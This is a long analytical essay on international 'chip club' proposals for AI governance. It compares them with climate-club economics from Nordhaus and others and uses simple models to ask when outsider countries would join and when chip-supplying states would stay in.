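O'Keefe's club would judge its own members and applicants. The states with the most advanced AI know best what to look for, and Trager and colleagues note that allies share secrets more readily with each other than with a global body. But the members doing the judging also sell the chips, so they might pass a valuable customer whose regulator does very little, or fail a country whose firms compete with their own. A rejected applicant would find it hard to tell whether the club had turned it down over safety or trade.

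A separate organisation reduces this problem, though it would not be fully independent of the suppliers in either of the other designs. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO's board to include states without frontier developers and experts from civil society. They would also consider reserving places for the most advanced AI states, which might otherwise stay away. They leave open whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations. The five permanent members of the Security Council agree less about AI than about civil aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons, and their disputes could paralyse an IAIO inside the UN.

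Belfield's separation between the agency and the chip agreement is mostly formal if the same allies run both. When he wrote, the IAEA had 178 member states, compared with 193 in the United Nations, so even governments hostile to Washington took part in the body that made the findings. An agency of a dozen allies would start without the authority that such broad membership gives. But it would have better evidence than the IAIO, because it would look at individual firms and data centres and might eventually inspect them, whereas the IAIO would mostly judge a country by its regulator. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

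Any judge would also need something reliable to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), quotes Britain's AI safety institute as saying that tests of AI models cannot yet provide confident assurance that a system is safe. A certificate would therefore be useful evidence that a country's regulator had run the agreed tests, but most people would take it to mean much more. The proposals in the review also differ on which models to test. Their thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, so the most lenient is 10,000 times the strictest.

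Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause a model's development. Their treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and they think it can be effective only if both the United States and China join. They see the trade bans in the IAIO proposal as one of several incentives for other countries to join, and a strong one if both powers adopted them.

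### Later proposals

Writers since 2025 have kept the idea of a small group of suppliers but have given it different tasks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations set the terms of chip exports, which national governments would enforce. Members would inspect major buyers and tell each other about licences they had refused. The suppliers would no longer write the rules alone, and the choice of host would determine which countries took part. A G7 council would include the United States, Japan and several European powers but leave out South Korea, Taiwan and almost all the countries that buy chips, while a United Nations council would let the buyers in.

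*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists steps to take before the treaty against superintelligence described in the first section, including keeping chip development and supply chains within a few countries. A draft article for such a treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would presume approval for chip sales within member countries. Buyers there would get chips without a separate test of their government's AI policy, because joining would already commit that government to the treaty's rules.

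*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes attaching conditions to chips instead of countries. If manufacturers built in tamper-resistant modules, auditors could check how a chip was being used wherever it went. Development banks and other funders would subsidise the first such chips for hospitals, farm advice and schools. The scheme would spare governments from having to grade one another. But someone would still have to decide what the modules permit, and the manufacturers' home governments would be well placed to do it.

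The most prominent recent version comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a developer of powerful AI models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued for compulsory outside testing of such models and for a government power to block those that present unacceptable risks. The Decoder reported that he also favours an international coalition of democracies that shares supply chains and denies adversaries access. This is close to Chips for Peace, except that O'Keefe did not settle whether members had to be democracies.

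Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replied that a closed coalition would struggle to verify compliance because it could not see what happened in the countries it shut out. It would also lack legitimacy, since those countries would have had no say in the rules. He wants a body with wider support to certify the most dangerous systems, and would give states highly exposed to AI-assisted attacks a central role in setting its standards. He admits that inspection is difficult even with broad participation. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme for biological weapons after a decade of negotiation.

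Ryan's point about verification is a good objection to a coalition that admits only democracies. It has less force against the IAIO, which could certify any country that met the standard. Ryan does not explain what would happen to a government that turned the inspectors away, so his own plan lacks the means of enforcement that supplier states would bring.

### What has become of the assumptions

Trager and colleagues hoped governments could agree on the structure of their organisation within six months of a global summit. Belfield thought his institutions might take years or decades. No government has founded either one, and some conditions that all three designs assumed have since changed.

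The three designs relied on the leading AI states regulating first and harmonising later. Belfield wanted to build on the international AI summits, the network of national safety institutes and President Biden's since-revoked reporting rules. In June 2026 Amodei was still calling for a law on compulsory testing and described Trump's new executive order as an incremental step. Congress has not yet passed such a law. The United States, which has the most power over the chip supply, would therefore have trouble meeting the entry condition in any of the designs. Under the strict version of the IAIO, Taiwan would then have to stop sending AI chips to American data centres, which no government in Taipei would do. The founders would have to exempt the United States, wait for it or begin with standards low enough for it to meet.

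Belfield also expected the chip controls to last, since both American parties supported them. Washington has kept controls, but it uses them for more purposes than he had in mind. Even Biden's diffusion rule was meant to balance control over technology with promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In December 2025 Trump's administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a dual-track policy in which Washington reviews chip exports by tiers while helping American consortia sell complete packages of AI technology abroad. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds the present approach more transactional than Biden's and less concerned with restricting access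 to frontier AI. A safety condition on export licences would have to compete with all these aims, and a government that has promised chips in return for investment will not want to cancel delivery over a weak regulator.

Enforcement has also turned out to require more than export rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can check how a buyer uses a chip, notice when it moves on through a third country, and stop the buyer from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The controls don't provide any of these abilities, so Belfield's fourth phase depends on the first three. Congress has taken up part of the problem with the Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at preventing the diversion of American chips to adversaries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which discusses the bill, argues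 that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

Other assumptions have held up better. Belfield wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if more compute stopped producing more capable models. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in this relationship but also observes it closely, wrote in 2026 that it had held for over a decade. The risks are also easier to demonstrate now. In 2024 O'Keefe had to argue from what future models might do, and he granted that existing ones were not very useful for planning a biological attack. Two years later Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments and banks, as proof that AI had become a matter of national security.

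None of the three authors settled what to do about China, and the question has become harder to postpone. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that Washington threaten to restrict trade to win limits that bind both sides. China is also courting the countries a club would need to attract, as O'Keefe warned it might. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping offered developing economies a China-led network for open-source AI at a summit in New Delhi in September 2026. That weekend, Trump rejected a proposal to slow frontier development on the grounds that America had to stay ahead of China.

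## When does a climate club hold together?

All these proposals assume that the founders would stay in the club and that other states would want to join. Economists have studied both assumptions most closely for climate change, where each country pays for its own emission cuts but the whole world shares the benefit.

### From swimming pools to treaties

The economic theory of clubs goes back to a 1965 article by the economist James Buchanan about goods that people can share but can also keep others from using, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everybody's dues but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should stop admitting people when the added crowding outweighs the savings. Nobody has to force the members to pay, because the club can keep out anyone who doesn't.

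Countries cannot be excluded from the benefits of a stable climate, so *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) ties climate action to tariff-free trade, which countries can withhold. It gives four conditions for a successful club. Members must share a benefit that resembles a public good. Each member must be better off after paying its dues. Members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. The membership must be stable, so that no one wants to leave.

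Many sanctions fail the condition that a penalty must cost the country imposing it little. If Europe penalises Russian energy companies, for example, Europeans pay more for energy. Nordhaus chose tariffs because a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it. When a large economy taxes imports, it buys less from abroad, and foreign sellers lower their prices to keep some of the business. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) explains that, in a simple market, this gain grows in proportion to the tariff, while the loss from reduced trade grows with the square of the tariff. The importer therefore gains overall at low rates, although the world as a whole loses. A state that withholds chips has no such gain, since it gives up sales.

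### Why countries do too little alone

The social cost of carbon is the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. Suppose it is $25, and a country with 10 percent of world output suffers 10 percent of the damage. Emitting another tonne costs that country $2.50, and the other $22.50 falls on foreigners. A government that cares only about its own population will pay up to $2.50 to avoid the tonne, and no more. Its best carbon price is therefore:

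country's carbon price = its share of world output × global social cost of carbon

Nordhaus defines a country's welfare as its output minus the cost of cutting emissions and minus climate damage. He then finds the policy that maximises a country's welfare while every other country's policy stays fixed. If ten equal countries all choose their policies this way, each sets a carbon price of $2.50, 10 percent of the efficient price. In his model, emission cuts rise in proportion to the price, so the world also makes only 10 percent of the efficient cuts.

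When countries differ in size, the world average carbon price equals the sum of their squared shares of world output, multiplied by the social cost of carbon. If one country produced half of world output and five others produced a tenth each, the average price would be 30 percent of the efficient level. A bigger country sets a higher carbon price because more of the damage it causes falls at home. Using actual national outputs, Nordhaus gets about 12 percent.

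### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Two countries can do better by agreeing to count the damage their emissions do to both of them. The economist Scott Barrett showed in the 1990s why expanding such an agreement to include every country usually fails.

Hagen and Schneider give a simple version with identical countries. Each unit of emission cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. Members of a coalition take one another's benefits into account, so in a coalition of four, each cuts 4 units.

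Suppose one of the four leaves. It goes back to 1 unit, which lowers its costs from 8 to 0.5. The other three now count the benefits to only three countries, so each of them makes 3 units instead of 4. Total cuts fall by 6 units, three from the country that left and three from the others. The country that left has saved 7.5 and lost 6, so leaving paid off. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

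| Members before one leaves | Cost it saves | Benefit it loses | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Stay |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | Leave |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | Leave |

The amount a country saves by leaving a coalition grows roughly with the square of the coalition's size, while the amount it loses grows only linearly. Stable coalitions are therefore limited to two or three members, whether there are ten countries or 200 and however bad climate change is. Nordhaus calculates that ten identical countries would form five pairs, which would raise the average carbon price from 10 to 20 percent of the efficient level. Larger coalitions can form under other assumptions, but mostly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

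Members could threaten to abandon their own emissions cuts if a country defects, but that would hurt them as well as the defector, so the threat is hard to believe when the group is large and the defector is small. A penalty from outside the climate problem, such as a tariff, avoids this difficulty. Barrett also reviewed existing treaties and, by Nordhaus's account, found very few that got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those that succeeded had outside penalties. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

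### Testing clubs with tariffs

Nordhaus then built a model of 15 regions, including single countries, such as the United States, China and India, and groups, such as the European Union. Club members had to charge at least an agreed carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne) and 11 tariff rates from zero to 10 percent, always setting the club's carbon price equal to the assumed social cost of carbon.

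For each combination he looked for a stable coalition, meaning one in which no region or group of regions could gain by joining or leaving. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 coalitions, and comparing each with every other would take about a billion comparisons, so he used a shortcut. A program started with one coalition, picked some regions at random and switched them from member to non-member or the reverse. It kept the change if every region that switched was better off, even if other regions lost. It repeated this until it could find no more changes to keep, usually within 100 rounds.

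His example for the United States shows how the incentives change. The carbon price is $25, and all the other high-income countries are already members. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | US stays out | US joins | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −0.3 | −11.9 | −11.6 |
| Climate damage avoided | 7.3 | 10.7 | +3.4 |
| **Total with no tariff** | **7.0** | **−1.2** | **−8.2** |
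| Effect of a 4 percent tariff on trade | −15.6 | 36.7 | +52.3 |
| **Total with a 4 percent tariff** | **−8.6** | **35.5** | **+44.1** |

With no tariff, joining the club costs the United States a net $8.2 billion a year, because it gets most of the benefit of other countries' emissions cuts either way. A 4 percent tariff turns this into a gain of $44.1 billion. Much of the gain comes from the $36.7 billion it makes by taxing imports from countries outside the club, and that income would disappear if they all joined. The United States would be better off joining even without that money, because the tariffs it would face as an outsider cost it $15.6 billion, more than the $8.2 billion cost of membership.

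In Nordhaus's model, none of the 15 regions joined the club without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. At a carbon price of $25, tariffs of 3 percent or more captured all the possible gains from cooperation, although Nordhaus gives the figure as 2 percent in his conclusion. At $50, a 5 percent tariff captured over 90 percent of the possible gains.

When the club required a carbon price of $100, it mostly collapsed. Even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region, and at medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than when the club required $50. Most regions preferred paying the tariff to cutting emissions so deeply. Since few regions had joined, few charged the tariff, which made staying out even easier.

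The cost of membership rises much faster than the carbon price. When the social cost of carbon is $25, a country with a tenth of world output would choose a price of $2.50 by itself and would have to raise it to $25 to join. When the social cost is $100, it would have to go from $10 to $100. If costs rise with the square of the cuts, as in the simple model, joining costs 16 times as much at $100 as at $25. The $8.2 billion in the American example would become about $130 billion, while the penalty for staying out would not change. A club can therefore hold together well when its members must make moderate cuts, but fail when they must cut as much as the problem requires.

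The European Union joined in 83 percent of the 40 combinations with a tariff, China in 63 percent, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. Countries with carbon-intensive economies pay more to cut emissions, and countries that trade a lot lose more from tariffs. When Nordhaus ran the program without a tariff, starting with the countries that had binding targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the coalition collapsed every time.

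In six of the 44 combinations, the program found no stable coalition. With a $50 carbon price and a 2 percent tariff, for example, it kept moving among small groups averaging about three members.

Nordhaus did not let members pay each other to join, because he thought payments would make the club less stable. Suppose three regions gain 300 from an agreement and split it equally, and any two can form a majority. Two could propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. A single carbon price gives members less to fight over. He would exempt very poor countries from the club's obligations until they reached middle income.

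### What if outsiders retaliate?

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would accept the club's tariffs without imposing their own. He proposed amending trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, which is a lot to ask of countries that did not want to join. He also warned that the scheme could damage an open trading system that had taken decades to negotiate.

In Hagen and Schneider's model, outsiders can respond to the club's tariffs with equal tariffs of their own. When two countries tax each other's goods at the same rate, both usually lose, so a country's losses in a trade war depend on how many countries are on the other side. If five of 15 equal countries form a club, each member faces tariffs from ten outsiders. A member that left would face tariffs only from the four remaining members, so the trade war gives it a reason to leave. In a club of 11, a member faces tariffs from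 four countries and would face them from ten if it left, so the trade war gives it a reason to stay. The turning point is a club of (N + 1)/2 members, where N is the number of countries, so it is eight in this example.

A large club may be stable, but it is hard to start, because having no club is also stable and the members of a small club are worse off while they try to build a large one. Hagen and Schneider also used a detailed model of world trade with regions similar to Nordhaus's. With a $25 social cost of carbon and 2 percent tariffs imposed by both the club and outsiders, a founder that was the only member would lose between roughly $10 billion, for the United States, and $30 billion, for China. Without retaliation, Nordhaus had found that the United States would gain $23 billion as the only member.

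*Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of the published version of Hagen and Schneider's study, reports that sanctions help only if the club is already large enough when it introduces them, and that both the European Union and the United States have to belong. Even a club that grows can cause large economic losses by distorting trade.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. It also allows retaliation, but instead of a small uniform tariff it uses the penalties that transfer the most welfare from outsiders to members. It then finds the highest carbon price at which every country would still join, so that no one has to impose the penalties. If the European Union and the United States found the club, that price is $53 a tonne, and world emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder,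 the price rises to $89 and emissions fall by 28 percent. That reduction is 68 percent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve, compared with 33 percent if the European Union starts alone.

The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the founders. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that the core members commit before anyone else decides. In Hagen and Schneider's model, any member can leave, including a founder. So retaliation need not destroy a club whose founders are large and committed, but it gives potential founders reason to hesitate. The United States is especially hard to pressure. Hagen and Schneider cite work by Böhringer and Rutherford which found that even a trade war would not be a credible threat against it, because it has so much market power.

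### Promises, refunds and two-tier clubs

Besides using tariffs, a club can attract members through conditional commitments, in which existing members promise to cut their emissions further if another country joins. Suppose that without these extra cuts, joining would cost India $10 billion more than it gained. If the extra cuts would spare India $12 billion in climate damage, India would do better to join. The existing members might gain too, because India's cuts would reduce their own climate damage.

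Promises to make deeper cuts if other countries join are an expensive way to recruit members, because the extra cuts also help countries that make no deal. In computer simulations of clubs that grow a few members at a time, these conditional commitments alone recruit almost no one. They work much better when combined with a club good, a benefit reserved for members, such as easier access to one another's markets. The club good brings a reluctant country close to joining, and the promise provides the remaining incentive. Each new member then enlarges the shared market, which makes the club more attractive to the next. These simulations assume that everyone believes the promises, which is optimistic because a government can't easily bind its successors to deeper cuts.

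In *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021) propose holding a club together with its members' own money. Countries pay an initial fee into a common fund, which invests it. Each year the fund pays some of the money back, with more going to countries that have cut emissions more. A country that leaves loses its claim to future refunds. They estimate that a fund of less than 0.5 percent of world output could keep all countries in the club, if they aim for smaller cuts than would be ideal. The refunds keep members in once they have paid, but countries still have to agree at the start on who pays how much. Nordhaus's example of the three regions suggests that this could be difficult.

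*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) models a club whose founders require a lower carbon price from other countries than from themselves. The United States and the European Union form a first tier with a high carbon price. All other countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. In the main version of the model, the first tier charges 60 percent of the social cost of carbon, and the rest of the world charges 43 percent of the first tier's price. With Iverson's social cost of $120 a tonne, the two prices are about $72 and $31.

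The world then makes 32 percent of the efficient emission cuts, compared with 7 percent with no cooperation and 9 percent if the same two founders formed an ordinary club that attracted no one else. The founders do more in the tiered club because raising their own price also raises everyone else's. The arrangement also saves money, since the rest of the world has many cheap ways to cut emissions. If the United States and the European Union made all the cuts themselves, the cost would be about 11 times what it would be if all countries shared the cuts efficiently. It would fall to 2.5 times if other countries charged even a tenth of the founders' price.

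Iverson largely assumes away the problem of retaliation by supposing that the founders can demand a fraction equal to their share of world output without starting a trade war. Iverson calls this rule ad hoc and tests other values. A country facing a $31 carbon price may well resent it less than a $72 one, but the model cannot predict the price at which it would retaliate. The founders also have to threaten each other with tariffs. If they threaten only the rest of the world, the cuts fall to 16 percent of the efficient level. Iverson expects some people to call the arrangement neocolonial bullying, but replies that someone has to apply pressure and that poorer countries would gain from lower climate damage while paying a lower carbon price.

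*Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus 2021) extends Nordhaus's earlier model from one period to many and finds that neither tariffs nor rapid technical progress alone would be enough to reach ambitious climate goals. Deep emissions cuts cost so much without better technology that countries accept the tariffs instead. Better technology lowers that cost, but countries still leave the rest of it to others if there are no tariffs. The two together can work because technology makes membership cheaper while tariffs still penalize countries that stay out.

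### Climate clubs in practice

No government has built the club that Nordhaus described. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on the terms of a "Climate Club" in December 2022, and the club opened fully a year later with 36 members. It works on issues such as common standards for low-carbon steel and cement, but has no minimum carbon price and no tariff on outsiders. The theory predicts that a club without penalties will be either small or undemanding, and this one has attracted many countries by requiring little of them. Earlier groups, such as the Major Economies Forum, were also mainly places to talk.

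Since January 2026, importers have owed the European Union a carbon border charge on the emissions from making the iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity they bring in. They will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027, at a price tied to the EU's own carbon market. The charge is meant mainly to stop factories from escaping European carbon costs by moving abroad.

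Nordhaus thought border charges of this type would do little to make countries join a club. A border charge reaches only emissions from goods that cross the border. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, for instance, so foreign charges could hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that if every country added the best possible border taxes to its own carbon price, the world would gain only 3.4 percent of what ideal carbon pricing could achieve.

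The European charge differs from the taxes in their model in two ways that should make it somewhat more effective. Their taxes depend on a foreign industry's average emissions, so a single firm gains nothing by becoming cleaner. Under the EU charge, importers can report each plant's verified emissions. The EU also deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, which the taxes in the model do not. This gives foreign governments a real incentive to introduce their own carbon price, because they can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. But the charge covers only a few industries, and a government can benefit without pricing the rest of its emissions.

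## Does climate-club theory carry over to chips?

Nordhaus's results depend on features of tariffs and carbon emissions that chips only partly share. Most of the differences make a chip club harder to hold together, but at least one makes it easier.

### What a refusal costs

Suppliers that refuse to export chips lose sales, without the gain that members of Nordhaus's climate club make from small tariffs. In *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Long (2025) estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year of a complete semiconductor break with China. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion. So about four-fifths of the lost business would go to places that a chip club would want as members, and the club would ask them to turn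 it down.

The estimate covers every kind of semiconductor, so it is too high for a club that withholds only AI chips. ITIF, which wants Washington to keep export controls to a minimum, also assumed that the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule to stop allied firms from taking over the sales. But *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that existing US controls had set off a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains, so losses may spread beyond the listed goods.

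A charge on exports to outsiders would come closer to Nordhaus's tariff than a ban would. In an invented example, a chip costs $20,000 to make, and buyers in an outsider country would take 40,000 of them at $60,000 each. Each $1,000 increase in price reduces sales by 1,000. The seller's most profitable price is $60,000, which earns it $1.6 billion. If its government now charges $10,000 per exported chip, the most profitable price rises to $65,000, and the seller sells 35,000 chips. Its profit drops to $1.225 billion, and the government collects $350 million. The supplier country as a whole loses only $25 million, compared with $1.6 billion under a ban, while the buyers are $187.5 million worse off.

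If many firms competed to sell the chips at cost, the supplier country would gain from the charge, as members of Nordhaus's climate club do. Nvidia already sells its chips for far more than they cost to make, so a charge would remove most of the supplier's loss without turning it into a gain.

But the outsider would still have 35,000 chips and no obligation to use them safely. Because only outsiders would pay, the supplier's treasury would also come to prefer them to members. The United States already takes a share of the revenue from some chip sales to China, according to the security news site The Cipher Brief.

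*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead proposes an import penalty, under which democracies would restrict AI services that lack a safety certificate. Members would pay more for some services but would not have to give up chip sales. Like Trager and colleagues' import ban, the penalty needs large markets to take part.

### One reckless developer

A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a climate club that covers half the world's emissions can address about half the problem. Whether this holds for AI depends on how the risks combine. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 18 percent. If nine join a safety scheme that cuts their own risk to 0.2 percent, the total falls to 4 percent, and partial membership has worked well. Now suppose the tenth developer is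 much more careless and has a 20 percent chance. The same effort by the other nine reduces the total only from 33 to 21 percent. If lax rules draw more developers to the tenth one's country, some of that gain disappears.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle, and restraint by the firm behind doesn't reduce it. If the same is true of states, a chip club needs only those at the frontier as members, but it also needs to stop the others from overtaking them without safeguards, which a limit on chips might do.

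Free-riding also works differently with AI. A country that leaves a climate agreement saves a lot of money and adds a little to global warming. A country whose own AI developer could cause a catastrophe can't rely on other countries' caution in the same way, because its developer could still cause one however careful they are. If its government believes in the danger, it has a selfish reason to regulate. The club would need its control over chips mainly to persuade governments that doubt the danger or think the gains are worth the risk.

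### A penalty that also protects

A tariff on an outsider's cars does almost nothing for the climate unless it persuades the outsider to join, but refusing to sell chips makes it harder to train a dangerous model even if the outsider never changes its rules. The suppliers therefore get some safety in return for their lost sales. Belfield relies on this when he asks why chip producers would supply a "compute haven" that undercut their own security, regulation and competitiveness. He also thinks supplier states take part in today's controls on China because they share a worry about Chinese capabilities and are allied with Washington.

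A chip club's offer of membership is harder to believe than a climate club's. A climate club gains whenever an outsider joins and cuts its emissions. A chip club that admits a country gives it the means to build powerful AI, and the country might later leave and keep the chips. Members that see the applicant as a rival may prefer to keep it out even if it complies. A government that expects to be kept out anyway has little reason to comply.

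A chip ban is also less proportionate than a tariff to the harm a country does by staying out of the club. Nordhaus estimates that if the United States stayed out of a climate club with a $25 carbon price, it would do $16 billion of extra damage a year to other countries, and that a 2 percent tariff would cost it $10 billion, which is at least of the same order of magnitude. A chip ban would hurt hospitals and universities even in a country that has no frontier developers and so endangers almost nobody.

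### Checking compliance

A carbon price is a single number that anyone can look up in a tax code or on an exchange. A government could still weaken it, for example by subsidising fuel, but other countries would have a fair chance of noticing. An AI safety standard has many parts, and some of them concern what happened inside a company's computers.

Cloud companies can observe a few of these parts. Heim and colleagues think the companies could probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and measure how much compute the job uses. Without access to the customer's code and data, the companies can't currently confirm which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

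Governments may refuse to allow closer inspection. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe that great powers have not submitted to inspections as invasive as those the IAEA carries out in smaller countries. Inspection can also make military AI less useful, which counting missiles does not do to missiles. A cyber weapon, for example, loses most of its value once an opponent knows about it.

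Hidden progress also makes restraint harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, letting each firm conceal its newest capabilities for a fixed time makes it more attractive to break an informal agreement to go slowly, because the firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

### When would an outsider join?

Countries facing tariffs from every large economy have few other places to sell, but countries that can't buy advanced chips can smuggle them, build their own chip industry, use larger numbers of older chips, or rent computing power abroad.

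A small model, which is only an illustration, shows how much this matters. Let B be the value to an outsider of full access to the club's chips, s the share of that value it could get elsewhere, and C the cost of complying with the club's rules, including any investment that lax rules would have attracted. The outsider joins if:

(1 − s) × B > C

Suppose B is 100 and C is 30. The outsider then joins if s is below 0.7. If it can replace half the value of the club's chips, s is 0.5 and membership brings it 50, which is more than C, so it joins. If it can replace four-fifths, membership brings only 20, and it stays out.

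Imperfect inspection makes compliance harder to secure. Suppose inspectors catch a country that cheats with probability p, and wrongly fail an honest one with probability f. An honest member then gets the chips with probability 1 − f, and a cheat gets them with probability 1 − p. Honesty pays only if:

(p − f) × (1 − s) × B > C

If s is 0.5, p must exceed f by more than 0.6, so inspectors who wrongly fail one honest country in ten must catch more than 70 percent of cheats. Countries that expect to get away with cheating would still want to join, so a club could have many members and still have a good deal of non-compliance.

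The share s will probably rise over time, and the club would help raise it by giving outsiders more reason to build the separate supply chain Sastry and colleagues warned of. How long this takes depends on inventories, switching costs and the time to build new capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A government may also seek its own supply before anyone threatens it. In the bargaining model of *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), countries set targets for secure supply so that others cannot coerce them. China, for example, set a goal of making 70 percent of the semiconductors it uses. That target covers all chips, so China could meet it and still lack the most advanced ones.

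If s starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 a year, the outsider in the example stops gaining from membership in the fourth year. If B also grows by 10 percent a year because AI becomes more useful, membership remains worthwhile until the seventh year. A club might therefore stay attractive for some time while substitutes improve, if the value of the newest chips grows quickly enough.

Stricter rules raise C, so fewer outsiders join. Suppose five outsiders could replace 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 percent of the club's chips, and B is 100 for each. Four join if compliance costs 30, two if it costs 55 and one if it costs 70. If each member's contribution to safety is proportional to what it spends, the club gets 120 units of safety from the mildest rules, 110 from the middle set and 70 from the strictest. Nordhaus's climate club also shrank when he raised its carbon price to $100. Bourany (2024) describes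 the same general trade-off for climate agreements, where broader membership requires a lower carbon tax.

A climate club has more room than a chip club to weaken its requirements in exchange for wider membership. A low carbon price still cuts some emissions, but a safety test too weak to detect a dangerous capability may achieve nothing, however many countries adopt it.

Complying also costs least in countries with no frontier developers, which have little to regulate, so the club would first attract the countries whose membership matters least. Their membership would still matter, because developers might otherwise move there. Iverson's two-tier climate club offers a partial solution, since a chip club could ask these countries only to report large clusters and to adopt the full rules if a frontier developer arrived. A lighter tier for a country that already had frontier developers would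 create the haven that the club is meant to prevent.

### When would a supplier stay?

A supplier stays in the club if:

G + P > R

A supplier stays in the club if G + P is greater than R, where G is the value of the extra security it gets from its own refusal to sell, P is the cost that others can impose on it for leaving, and R is the profit on the sales it gives up by staying. Suppose G is $8 billion a year, P is $10 billion and R is $15 billion. The supplier stays, because G + P is $18 billion. If the outsider's demand grows until R reaches $20 billion, the supplier leaves.

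One supplier's departure can lead others to leave. Suppose a second supplier also started with 8, 10 and 15. Once the first supplier sells, the outsider gets chips anyway, so the second supplier's refusal to sell protects it much less and G falls to 1. Fewer members remain to punish it, so P falls to 6. Competition from the first supplier also lowers R, perhaps to 9. The second supplier now leaves too, because G + P is 7, which is less than R.

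Chip suppliers have a real temptation to keep exporting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes an estimate that export restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. It also cites a study of thirty firms that found no damage to innovation from the US controls, which counts against ITIF's warning that lost sales will reduce research. A supplier might therefore lose a lot of revenue without losing its technical lead.

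Officials also disagree about whether refusing to sell makes a country safer. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, has argued for exporting American technology on a large scale. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) describes the policy as a bet that buyers of American hardware will stay loyal to American software, and argues that this bet rests on a misunderstanding of how AI works. If the White House is right, G is negative, and only P can keep the supplier in the club.

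P is also very uneven. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, describes a formal model in which a dominant state combines threats across several economic relationships to win concessions. The United States could combine threats this way against an ally that left the club, using its export rules, access to its market and its defence commitments. No ally has comparable leverage over the United States, so US membership would depend mostly on the country's own view of G and R.

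### How far formal models go

No formal model from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover a club in which chip suppliers decide whether to stay while outsiders decide whether to accept safety rules. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, comes closest to modelling the joining condition. Its actors compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost tends to fall once someone has demonstrated the capability, so more actors find it worth acquiring. However, actors in this model can't gain access by accepting rules, which is the exchange a club is meant to offer.

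Another model supports the worry about strictness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Yoon and colleagues found that overly strict export controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while lenient ones allow persistent evasion. A club would face the same trade-off in setting its terms of supply, and harsh terms could reduce its membership in two ways, by raising both C and s.

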